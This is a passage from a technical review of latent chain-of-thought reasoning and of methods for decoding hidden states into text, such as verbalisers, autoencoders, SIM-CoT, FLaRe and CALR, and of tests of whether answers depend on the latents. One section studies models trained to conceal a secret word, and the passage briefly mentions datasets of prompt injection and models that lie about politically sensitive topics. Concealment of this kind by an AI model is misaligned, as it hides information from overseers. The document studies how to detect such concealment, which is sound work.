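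Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from descriptions and found that removing a true claim worsened reconstruction slightly more, on average, than removing a false one. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of invented claims did not fall during training.

Denamganaï tested how well the reconstructor could tell a true description from a false one. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the original description and up to eight alternatives into vectors, and Denamganaï counted how often the original's vector was closer than an alternative's to the actual hidden state. The original was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies that contained one false claim. The 95% interval for the 60.2% figure is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

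Falsifying one claim in a description, for example by changing only "trademark" to "copyright", increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as the angle from the original state. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor is therefore more sensitive to wording than to a single false claim.

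The test depends on the original descriptions being true. Since verbalisers invent details, some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would move the result closer to 50%. All the claims also concerned the input text, so the test doesn't measure how well descriptions capture the model's own reasoning.

The warm start seems to affect the plausibility of an autoencoder's claims much more than reconstruction does. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a standard warm start and trained another to start out making implausible claims. By the end of training, the two autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

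The independent autoencoder that Chalnev (2026) built for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* has similar limits. It identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but its descriptions often preserve the structure of a situation while changing the details. For a word problem about Alice giving away apples, one description has Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description could still be enough to distinguish the state from the 999 others, because most of them have nothing to do with giving things away.

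In a separate test, GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, and Chalnev compared its answers with linear probes on the same states. The probes were more accurate on all six tasks. They scored 88.5% on whether a text was positive, against 72.5% for the descriptions, and 99.5% against 50.7% on identifying its language. Training the autoencoder on multilingual text raised the descriptions' language score to 78.5%. A probe is trained on the exact question, while the verbaliser writes a general description, so the gap measures how much the description leaves out rather than how often it is false.

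A verbaliser can leave out the information that someone studying hidden reasoning wants, as an arithmetic test shows. The model read expressions such as "4 * 7 =", and the verbaliser described the model's hidden state just before the answer. For two-digit answers, none of the verbaliser's 50 descriptions contained the correct number, but a linear probe on the same states identified the first digit every time.

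### Separating reading from answering

One possible fix is to make text inversion explicit. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced AVPO, which splits the verbaliser's work between two models. The first, the inverter, receives the hidden state from the end of a short text and tries to reconstruct that text. It isn't given a question, so it can't tailor the reconstruction to one. A separate frozen model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

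The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then generates eight versions for each hidden state and learns to prefer those that score higher for preserving the text's overall meaning, a specific detail, and its names and numbers.

On hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO's best scores were 62.5% for recovering the gist and 62.4% for recovering details, 17.1 and 9.3 percentage points above those of the best earlier method. The gist score came from an inverter built on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the detail score from one built on Llama-3.1-8B itself. The same model judged the results and supplied the training rewards, which may have raised AVPO's scores.

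On 250 clinical summaries with a different judge, AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for earlier trained readers. But it gave the correct name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. It identified the patient's sex 70% of the time, no better than the question-answering model did without any text. Preference training also made the reconstructions much more repetitive.

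AVPO makes errors easier to locate, because a person can compare the reconstruction with the original text before looking at any answers. But its goal is to recover text the researcher already has, so it doesn't show that the method recovers privileged information. This is a particular problem for latent tokens, because the text before them contains the question. An inverter trained this way could recover the question perfectly and reveal none of the silent steps.

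### Secret words that the text doesn't contain

Models trained to conceal a word provide better evidence of privileged information. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models. Each version hinted at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They described the hidden states of these versions using autoencoders trained only on the original models. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

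Hints in the model's replies could have given the word away, so Torrielli and colleagues also looked at the prompt alone, which contained none of the three words and was identical for all three versions. There the descriptions named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text and the verbaliser were the same for every version, neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain this difference, and the information must have come from the hidden states.

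An auditor who didn't know the secret would still have to pick it out from the other words in the descriptions. Reading every position also takes a lot of compute, so Torrielli and colleagues tested ways to choose positions in advance. They used 4.7 million descriptions from tests of concealment and prompt injection (hostile text meant to redirect a model).

Torrielli and colleagues compared 13 signals from the model's computation, such as uncertainty about the next token, with a simple classifier that ranked positions using only a token's place in the chat. The classifier usually did better. On three of four datasets, reading its top 5% of positions preserved at least 95.8% of the success rate from reading them all. On the fourth, where the evidence was spread throughout the conversation, it preserved 81.3%. Success meant finding at least one description relevant to the threat. For most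 of the data, they did not check whether such descriptions were true.

According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), activation oracles trained on a model that conceals a concept can become unable to report that concept.

### Controls for a verbalisation experiment

An experiment on latent tokens should include runs in which the verbaliser receives no hidden state, or one from an unrelated problem. Answers it still gets right in those runs are not evidence that it can read hidden states. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of a study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends a test without hidden states as a standard check. When they studied Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, the oracle did at least as well without hidden states as with them, because it was built from the same kind of model and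 already knew the facts.

One way to check whether a verbaliser is guessing is to have another model answer from the question alone. That model will often succeed at grade-school arithmetic, so the most informative problems are those the target gets wrong. In the problem about Bailey's savings, Coconut wrongly answers 140, the sum of 100 and 40. A verbaliser that describes this addition is probably reporting the state, while one that describes the correct subtraction may have solved the problem itself. Li and colleagues propose a similar test for ordinary text models, using questions that the target and reader answer differently. If the reader switches to the target's answer when given the target's hidden states, it is probably using information from them.

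A linear probe on the same states can help show whether they contained the information that a verbaliser failed to report. When a verbaliser succeeds, researchers should also compare its description with false ones that differ from it in a single claim, because unrelated descriptions are too easy to rule out.

An oracle that answers consistently is not necessarily reporting the hidden state. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer comes with no indication of certainty. One remedy is to keep only the answers it gives repeatedly, but an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would pass this check.

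Testing a claim about what a hidden state does requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim in the description, then using the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's hidden state and check whether its behaviour changes to match the edited claim. In the crossword problem, changing 30 to 20 in the description of a latent token should change the model's answer from 70 to 60.

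## Can a model be trained so that its latent steps decode into text?

A model can be trained so that its latent steps decode into text, at least on arithmetic. The verbalisers described so far read models that nobody trained to be readable. Other researchers build a decoder into the training, usually with a loss that is low when the decoder can recover the written reasoning from the latent tokens. In the best of these systems, the latent steps decode into complete chains of equations. However, a model can achieve a low loss and still reach its answer by a different route from the decoded reasoning, and at least one of these systems does.

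### One written step per latent token

*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Coconut's accuracy rose as the number of latent tokens increased to four, then collapsed to 12.5% at five. The collapsed model's latent tokens had become very similar to each other, and projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers and almost no operators. The paper attributes the collapse to the training loss, which never specifies which latent token should hold which step.

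SIM-CoT specifies this with a second language model, which has the same architecture as the first and acts as a decoder. It receives the k-th latent token, zₖ, and learns to write the k-th step of the reference solution. In the crossword problem, it would receive the first latent token and learn to write "10 × 3 = 30". If the step consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, its loss is

Lₖ = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | zₖ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

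Training adds these losses to the usual loss on the answer. The gradient runs back through the decoder into the latent token and the model that produced it, so the model learns to produce latent tokens that the decoder can easily turn into the text of the step. The model doesn't need the decoder at run time, but researchers can keep it to read the latent tokens.

On GPT-2, this raised Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that writes out its steps. CODI, which already learns from written solutions through its teacher task, gained only 0.6 points on GPT-2 but 3.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains don't show that the answer relies on the decoded steps. The step loss also changes the weights the model uses to write its answer, so it could improve accuracy without making the answer depend more on the latent tokens.

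The one-to-one pairing is also rigid. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that a long solution must fit several steps into one latent token, while a short one leaves some latent tokens with no target. They match latent tokens to written tokens through a shared set of learned reference vectors, so one latent token can correspond to several written ones and vice versa. On GPT-2, their method reached 44.4%, compared with 42.1% for a SIM-CoT model built on CODI. However, it has no decoder, so it offers no new way to read the steps.

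*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that a separate decoder has another drawback, because the step loss no longer passes through the output layer that the model uses to write its answer. A latent token could therefore work well for the decoder but contribute little to the answer. The paper's main method avoids this by training the latent tokens to produce the right steps through the model's own output layer.

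The same approach works outside arithmetic. In *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026), a model answers questions by searching a collection of documents, and produces both its thoughts and search queries as latent tokens. An optional decoder translates these into ordinary language. The system performs within 5% of comparable systems that write everything out, with about 90% less delay. The search engine receives the latent query, not the decoded one, and the two could differ. Researchers could check this by searching with the decoded query and seeing whether it returns the same documents.

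### Latent tokens from a fixed list

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces continuous vectors with tokens from a fixed list. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), builds this list from written solutions. It renders each solution as an image and compresses it into a short series of vectors with DeepSeek-OCR2, a system for reading text in images. It then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 10,000 learned vectors, and trains a decoder to recover the text from these entries. The 10,000 entries are added to a language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to write a few of them before its answer. It uses about six per arithmetic problem, compared with 127 tokens of ordinary text.

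The decoder keeps learning to translate the new tokens while the language model learns to use them. The decoder's loss does not affect the language model, unlike in SIM-CoT, where the loss trains the model to be easier to decode.

The decoded text usually has the right arithmetic but can get other details wrong. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The decoded solution correctly computes 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but it uses miles instead of metres and describes the 180 as the length of a single sprint. In another, the decoded text changes Eliza to Ethan and her overtime to "extra comic pays", but its steps still lead to the right total, 400 + 60.

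Chang, Liu and colleagues consider these errors trivial. The arithmetic is what matters for the answer, but the errors also show what the decoder does when information is missing. It isn't given the question, and the latent tokens apparently don't contain Eliza's name, so it fills in a plausible one. It could make up a number just as fluently, and nothing in the text would show which details were invented.

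DLR also uses the decoded text as a training signal. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second language model reads the question and the decoded solution, and the reasoner receives a reward if the second model answers correctly. Adding this reward raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the second model can sometimes solve the problem from the question alone, so the reasoner can receive the reward even when the decoded solution is poor.

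### FLaRe: compressing the whole solution

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) introduces FLaRe, which uses three Llama models to compress the whole solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. Individual latent tokens are not assigned their own steps.

An encoder turns a written solution into the eight vectors, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the solution from those vectors alone. Together they form an autoencoder, which cannot solve a new problem because it needs a finished solution as input.

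The third model, the flow model, learns to produce the vectors from the question. Let z be the eight vectors for a solution and ε a set of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes them in varying proportions, with t between 0 and 1:

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tz

The flow model takes the question and zₜ as input and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the solution. At run time no solution is available, so the model starts from pure noise and takes 20 small steps in the direction it predicts. The same model then writes the answer from the question and the resulting vectors. The decoder, now frozen, can translate those vectors into equations, but the model never receives this text as input.

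This gives two ways to score each problem. Direct accuracy is based on the answer the model writes itself, and decoded accuracy is based on the last number in the decoded equations.

| Autoencoder | Solutions reconstructed exactly | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vectors (default) | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 32 vectors | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| 8 vectors, decoder writes equations only | 98.5% | 48.6% | 55.6% |
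| 8 vectors, decoder writes equations or sentences | 99.1% | 50.7% | 61.3% |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison. In the version with two decoder routes, the decoder also learns to write the solution in sentences, for which it gets the question as an extra input. Decoded accuracy is always measured on the equations, which the decoder writes without seeing the question.

With 32 vectors, the autoencoder reconstructs text almost perfectly, but accuracy falls by about 20 points. The extra vectors let the encoder preserve more detail, which the flow model then has to generate from the question alone. Across 66 autoencoders, the correlation between reconstruction and decoded accuracy was only −0.12. A decoder's success on vectors made from written solutions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will read the vectors that a model generates.

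Decoded accuracy is higher than direct accuracy partly because the decoder can repair mistakes. While training it, Ouali and colleagues replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens at random and added noise to half of the codes, but still required the decoder to write the correct solution. The decoder therefore learned to turn slightly wrong vectors into well-formed equations. Ouali and colleagues describe the gap between the two accuracies as a measure of the errors that the decoder hides.

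A second training stage narrows the gap between direct and decoded accuracy. The model makes eight attempts at each new problem, the decoder turns them into text, and those with the right final answer become new training targets. The model also learns to answer from vectors it generated itself. Direct accuracy rises from 55.3% to 59.1% and decoded accuracy from 61.3% to 62.6%. The filter checks only the final number, so a solution with wrong steps can still become a target.

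The model's answers can also be more accurate than its decoded equations. When the final model takes one step from the noise instead of 20, its answers are right 56.7% of the time, but the decoded equations are right only 36.6% of the time. So on at least a fifth of the problems, the model answers correctly while its decoded reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

### Does FLaRe's answer follow the decoded steps?

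Ouali and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that differ in one number. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model has to say how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, from 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the paired question Ann is 8, which gives 16 and then 19. They ran the model on the second question, saved its latent vectors and inserted them while the model answered the first. An answer of 19 means the model followed the inserted vectors, and 21 means it followed the question.

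Across 824 pairs, the final FLaRe model followed the inserted vectors 37% of the time, while a model given the paired question's written steps followed those steps 97% of the time. The gap is mostly because FLaRe often gets the paired question wrong, so the inserted vectors can't lead to the right answer. On pairs where it could solve both questions, it followed the vectors 76% of the time, down from 91% before the second training stage. That stage improved accuracy but made the model rely somewhat more on the question.

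When the change in a pair affected an intermediate value, such as the 16 in Ann's case, they also decoded the inserted vectors. For CODI and Coconut, they projected each latent token onto the vocabulary and took the top token.

| Model | Decoded text shows the paired question's values | Answer matches the paired question's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, final | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
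| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

When FLaRe's answer follows the inserted vectors, the decoded text contains the matching values more than 90% of the time. For CODI the figure is about 40%, but part of the gap arises because CODI's vectors are read from a single top token, a much weaker method than FLaRe's trained decoder. In about 40% of pairs, FLaRe's decoded text contains the new intermediate value but the model does not give the new answer. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of these cases to mistakes later in the inserted reasoning.

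This is better evidence of faithfulness than a match with a gold trace, because the decoded text and the answer change together. But it doesn't show that the model used the intermediate steps. FLaRe's training solutions end with the answer, so the eight vectors encode the 19 as well as the 16, and the model could copy the 19 without using the 16. CODI's training avoids this problem by leaving out the last step. With FLaRe, researchers could test for copying by encoding a solution whose steps contradict its final number, then checking whether the model's answer matches the steps or the final number.

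### How much does the decoder add?

A strong decoder, like a large probe, can finish a calculation that the model never completed. The risk is greater with a decoder because it is a language model trained on thousands of equations.

Results with FLaRe suggest that the decoder's strength matters. Replacing a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter decoder with a 3-billion-parameter one raised decoded accuracy from 46.7% to 53.2%. One explanation Ouali and colleagues offer is that the encoder can leave out details that a stronger decoder can recover. But direct accuracy, which is measured on answers written without the decoder, rose by about as much, from 40.8% to 47.1%, so the larger decoder must also have led to vectors that were more useful to the model.

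Hiding the question from the decoder limits how much the decoder can contribute, since it can complete a calculation but can't start one from nothing. FLaRe hides the question when decoding equations but not when decoding sentences, so the sentences are weaker evidence, though easier to read. The controls suggested for verbalisers, such as linear probes and problems that the model gets wrong, would also work here.

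### Making the answer depend on the latents

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for latent reasoning. The answer must rely on the latents, meaning that removing them while keeping the question the same changes the model's output. The latents must also carry a valid derivation, meaning that a fixed decoder, given only the latents, recovers correct reasoning for that problem.

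They found that two earlier systems each fail one of these requirements. DLR's latents decode into relevant reasoning, but its answers don't depend on them. Accuracy was 53% with the original latents, 52% with random ones and 51% with none. When the answering step received the latents but not the question, accuracy fell to 1%. The decoded solutions about James and Eliza may therefore have had little to do with how the model reached its answers. This test used the version of DLR without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the reward for useful decoded text changes the result.

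Render-of-Thought trains continuous latents to match images of written solutions. Removing or randomising these latents cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with latents from a different problem left it at 42%. Accuracy therefore depends on the latents, but hardly on which problem they came from. The decoder also recovered no reasoning from them.

Render-of-Thought also shows that meeting both requirements is not quite enough. A model's latents could decode into a perfect derivation even if the model, like Render-of-Thought, needs only their presence and not their content. Swapping latents between problems tests for this, because it changes the content and leaves the format intact.

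Wei, Jiang and colleagues propose CALR, which trains the latents through a frozen reader that never sees the question. The reader has to produce both the answer and the derivation, so everything specific to the problem must pass through the latents. A second frozen decoder also has to recover the derivation. One version of CALR then trains the reasoning model itself to write the answer, sometimes hiding the question so that the model learns to use the latents.

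With 32 latents, this version scored 63.8% on arithmetic, compared with 37.8% for Render-of-Thought and 81.2% for a model that writes out its reasoning. Swapping in latents from another problem reduced CALR's accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though it still had access to the question. The decoded text contained 74% of the intermediate values for its own problem and 7% of those for other problems. CALR's answers therefore depend on latents that contain relevant steps. But CALR is also trained to make its latents reveal the answer, so, like FLaRe, it could copy the answer from them without using the steps.

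### Keeping chosen facts readable

Ordinary language models can also be trained to make particular facts decodable from their hidden states. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) developed such a method in response to problems with natural language autoencoders. In a small synthetic setting where the true content of every state was known, the autoencoder's verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording that was of little use to a separately trained reconstructor.

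Dingeto's method, RECAP, leaves the verbaliser's training alone and changes the target model. It attaches linear classifiers, called heads, that predict chosen facts from a hidden state, and trains them together with the model:

L = L_LM + w · L_head

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_head is the classifiers' loss, and w sets the balance between them. Dingeto tested the model with new linear probes to avoid judging it by classifiers it had adapted to.

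In the synthetic setting, the probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalisers decoded them into text almost without error, and the private codes disappeared. The model's text-prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats per token. On a real model, Pythia-160M, keeping 64 chosen words decodable raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out no increase. With 512 words, the loss rose by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18% less probability.

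On Pythia, verbalisers benefited less from RECAP than probes did. They reported the chosen content correctly 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, and near zero without it. When probes were used to check a verbaliser's claims, they scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. Dingeto also edited explanations to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probes separated true claims from these lies with an AUROC of 0.95 with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

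Dingeto calls a claim faithful if it is true of the hidden state and affects the reconstruction. This definition explicitly leaves out whether the claim describes the model's later computation. RECAP therefore makes chosen information decodable but doesn't ensure that the model uses it. Researchers also have to choose the information in advance, which is hard for reasoning they don't expect.

### Mixing written and latent steps

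Some models write part of their reasoning as text and do the rest in latent steps. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents VITAL, which chooses between the two at every position. A small network computes a probability from the current hidden state. If the probability is above a threshold, the model writes a token and feeds it back as usual. Otherwise it feeds back the hidden state, as Coconut does.

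To create training examples, Zhou and colleagues use an existing tool to score the importance of each token in a written solution. They keep the top 20% of tokens in each step and replace every stretch between them with one latent token. The model is trained on these mixed solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewards short, correct ones. On GPT-2, its average accuracy was 9.6% higher in relative terms than that of earlier fully latent methods, and on Llama-3.2-1B it was 5.1% higher. Keeping the most important tokens also worked better than keeping random ones.

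The written tokens can be read without a decoder, and the model receives them as input, so they can affect what follows. But the latent tokens between them have no training target, as in Coconut. A reader sees a few key numbers and words without the computation that connects them, and the written part can be unfaithful, like any chain of thought.

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, make the latent steps readable too. Their agents reason in latent steps and switch to text to use tools such as a search engine. Before a hidden state h goes back in as input, a small network called HybridLink adjusts it:

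R(h) = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from written solutions and pushes R(h) towards the embedding of the word originally at that position. An observer can then read a latent step by finding the token whose embedding is closest to R(h). Repeating this for every step turns the whole latent stretch into rough text. On 11 benchmarks, the agents performed 10.4% better on average than the text-based and latent systems Zou and colleagues compared them with, and used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens.

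The agents use this reading only to decide when to leave latent mode, which they do when the closest token is the closing marker. For everything else, they use the full vector, which can differ from the embedding of its closest token and carry information that the rough text omits. Replacing every latent vector with that embedding would measure how much the omitted information matters. If the agent's answers and tool calls stayed the same, the rough text would contain everything they depended on.

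## Does the answer depend on the latent tokens at all?

Answers to open-ended arithmetic problems usually depend on the latent tokens in small models, but answers to logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions often depend on them very little. Researchers need to check for this dependence before calling a decoded account faithful. If a model would give the same answer whatever its latent tokens contained, even a perfect translation of them wouldn't explain that answer. The latent tokens of the model DLR, for example, decode into sensible solutions, but its answers hardly depend on them.

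### Four tests and how to read them

In early stopping, a researcher cuts the latent stretch short, for example by inserting the closing marker after two latent tokens instead of six, and checks whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer with no latent tokens, it can reach that answer without them. If the answer changes, the missing tokens probably contributed, although the change may also occur because the model was always trained with six.

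Replacement keeps all the latent positions but changes their contents. Zeros are the simplest choice, but a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the answer may change only because the input is unusual. The average latent token for each position is more typical and still removes whatever was specific to the problem. A third option is random noise scaled to the length of the original vector. If accuracy stays the same under even one uninformative replacement, the model did not need the original content to reach that accuracy. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) makes this argument about models that reason over images.

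A transplant inserts latent tokens from a different problem, so the vectors are realistic but their content is wrong. The result is most informative when the model switches to the answer that the transplanted content implies. A switch to some other answer shows only that the model is sensitive to the tokens. If the answer stays the same, the model either ignores the tokens or relies more on the question.

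Researchers can also edit the question instead of the latent tokens, so that the right answer changes. If the model keeps its old answer, it has not followed the reasoning that the new question requires, whatever its latent tokens decode to. Even if it switches to the new right answer, it may have done so without using its latent tokens.

### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied early stopping to their Coconut and CODI models. They compared each model's answer after zero to five latent tokens with its answer after six, and measured what share of the tokens the model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead.

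| Share of reasoning needed for a stable answer | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 47.1% | 97.7% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Written reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 54.7% | 74.7% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent reasoning models almost always reach their final answer before the first latent token. On arithmetic, they need some of their latent tokens, but a smaller share than the models that write out their steps do.

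Early stopping only detects changes in the model's top answer, so it would miss latent tokens that increase the model's confidence in that answer without changing it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also measured the final answer's probability, which averaged close to 1 on the logic datasets however many latent tokens the model had. Replacing every latent token with the average for its position changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

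On arithmetic, the same replacement lowered accuracy by between 5.8 points (Coconut on Llama) and 31.5 points (CODI on GPT-2). The 31.5-point drop left CODI at about 11%, below the 16.8% of the GPT-2 model that answers immediately. The average tokens may therefore have pushed CODI toward wrong answers as well as removing information, in which case the drop is larger than the original tokens' contribution.

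These results show that Coconut doesn't need latent tokens to find the answer on ProsQA, though it may search in some way as it reads the question. Hao and colleagues had argued that it solves ProsQA by exploring several branches at once in its latent tokens.

### One model, three ways to answer

If latent tokens don't explain Coconut's lead over the immediate-answer model on ProsQA, its training on written solutions might.

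To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can each answer immediately, write out their steps or use latent tokens, depending on a marker after the question. Cywinski and colleagues had introduced this design for CODI on arithmetic. Training sums the losses for the three modes, so they share the same weights and data.

| Accuracy of three-mode models | Immediate | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
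| ProsQA: Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| ProsQA: CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| ProsQA: Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| ProsQA: CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| GSM8K-Aug: Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| GSM8K-Aug: CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| GSM8K-Aug: Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| GSM8K-Aug: CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

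The advantage of latent tokens disappears on ProsQA. It also disappears on PrOntoQA, where the two modes are never more than 0.3 points apart. The gap between the separately trained models therefore seems to come from their training, not from the extra computation at run time.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Latent tokens improved CODI on GPT-2 by 5.9 points, made little difference to Coconut, and slightly hurt CODI on Llama. Cywinski and colleagues had found a 4.9-point gain for CODI on Llama, so the sign of this small effect varies between training runs. Both results are far below the 24.7-point gap that Shen and colleagues measured between separately trained models.

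However, the three-mode models are worse at latent reasoning than models trained only for that. Coconut on GPT-2 falls from 33.1% to 22.1% on arithmetic, perhaps because a small network has to learn three tasks at once. The comparison may understate how much latent tokens can help when a model is trained only for latent reasoning.

### Removing one step at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests the latent tokens individually. It sets one of the six to zero, lets the model recompute all the later ones and counts how often the final answer changes, whether for better or worse. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%.

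Replacing latent tokens with zeros generally changed more answers in Coconut than in CODI when both used the same base model, and it changed fewer answers with larger base models. The effect varied by position, often peaking in the middle of the sequence. Five other replacements, including averages and several kinds of noise, gave a similar pattern across positions on a CODI model, so the pattern doesn't depend on using zeros.

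These rates probably understate how much the answer depends on the latent tokens as a group, because the other five tokens remain and may hold the same information.

The study also measured how altering one step affects later ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to quantify the shift in the model's probabilities for the correct answer, read out at a later step. In written reasoning, most of the influence ran from each step to the next. In latent reasoning, much of it skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran from an early step straight to the last. Someone who reads six decoded latent tokens in order as a chain of deductions may therefore be imposing an order that the computation doesn't have.

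Another experiment used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently across runs. When the researchers scored "yes" and "no" as the model's next words, one answer already dominated at the first latent step. A separate readout of the same hidden states found substantial support for both answers until the last step. So the losing answer can remain decodable long after the other has become the more likely output.

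### Swapping tokens between questions

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reasoning for one question with the reasoning for another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a Coconut version and a version that writes out its reasoning. Swapping the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping the latent tokens lowered it by at most 3.4 points and raised it slightly for two of the models.

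The swap changed 8% to 23% of Coconut's answers, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so accuracy alone understates the effect. With written reasoning, the swap changed 53% to 75% of answers.

Zhang and colleagues also nudged hidden states in a direction meant to change the character of the response, such as its tone. This often worked on written reasoning tokens but rarely on latent ones. The comparison is uneven because there were only five latent tokens to nudge, while a written chain usually has many more.

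They then tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. In one experiment, option C was the correct answer to about 75% of the training questions. The trained model chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with roughly 30% after training on balanced data. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage that hinted at the answer. Accuracy was close to 100% when a test passage hinted at the right answer, 13% with no such passage, and almost zero when the passage hinted at a wrong answer.

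Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut encourages shortcuts, but they trained only Coconut models on the biased data, and a model that writes its reasoning might have learned the same shortcuts. They point out that errors caused by the hints rose from about 20% after the first pass through the data to nearly 100% after the second. The first pass used only written reasoning and the second introduced latent tokens, but by the end of the second pass the model had also seen the biased data twice.

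### Accuracy rises while answers stop following the question

The most detailed evidence on logic puzzles comes from *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026), which edited ProsQA questions and tracked the models' responses throughout training. Suppose the question in the earlier example is whether Tom is a zhorpus or a jompus. Changing "every wumpus is a zhorpus" to "every wumpus is a jompus" makes "jompus" the right answer without changing anything else.

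A search program confirmed that a single edit made the original answer unreachable and the other one reachable in 405 of the 500 test questions. In the other 95, no single edit could switch the answer because there were alternative paths.

With A as the right answer to the original question and B as the right answer to the edited one, Jin and colleagues measured

P(model answers B after the edit | model answered A before it)

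This share was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI and 0.3% for a model that answers immediately. Coconut was still the most accurate of the four on the original questions, answering 391 of the 405 correctly. On 326 of those 391, it gave the same answer after the edit had made that answer wrong.

The immediate-answer model was right on 80.2% of the original questions but followed almost none of the edits. The puzzles therefore seem to contain other cues that point to the original answer and survive the edit. Coconut was right 96.8% of the time after edits that left the answer the same, so it wasn't confused by just any change to the text. However, a model that ignores every edit would also do well on this control.

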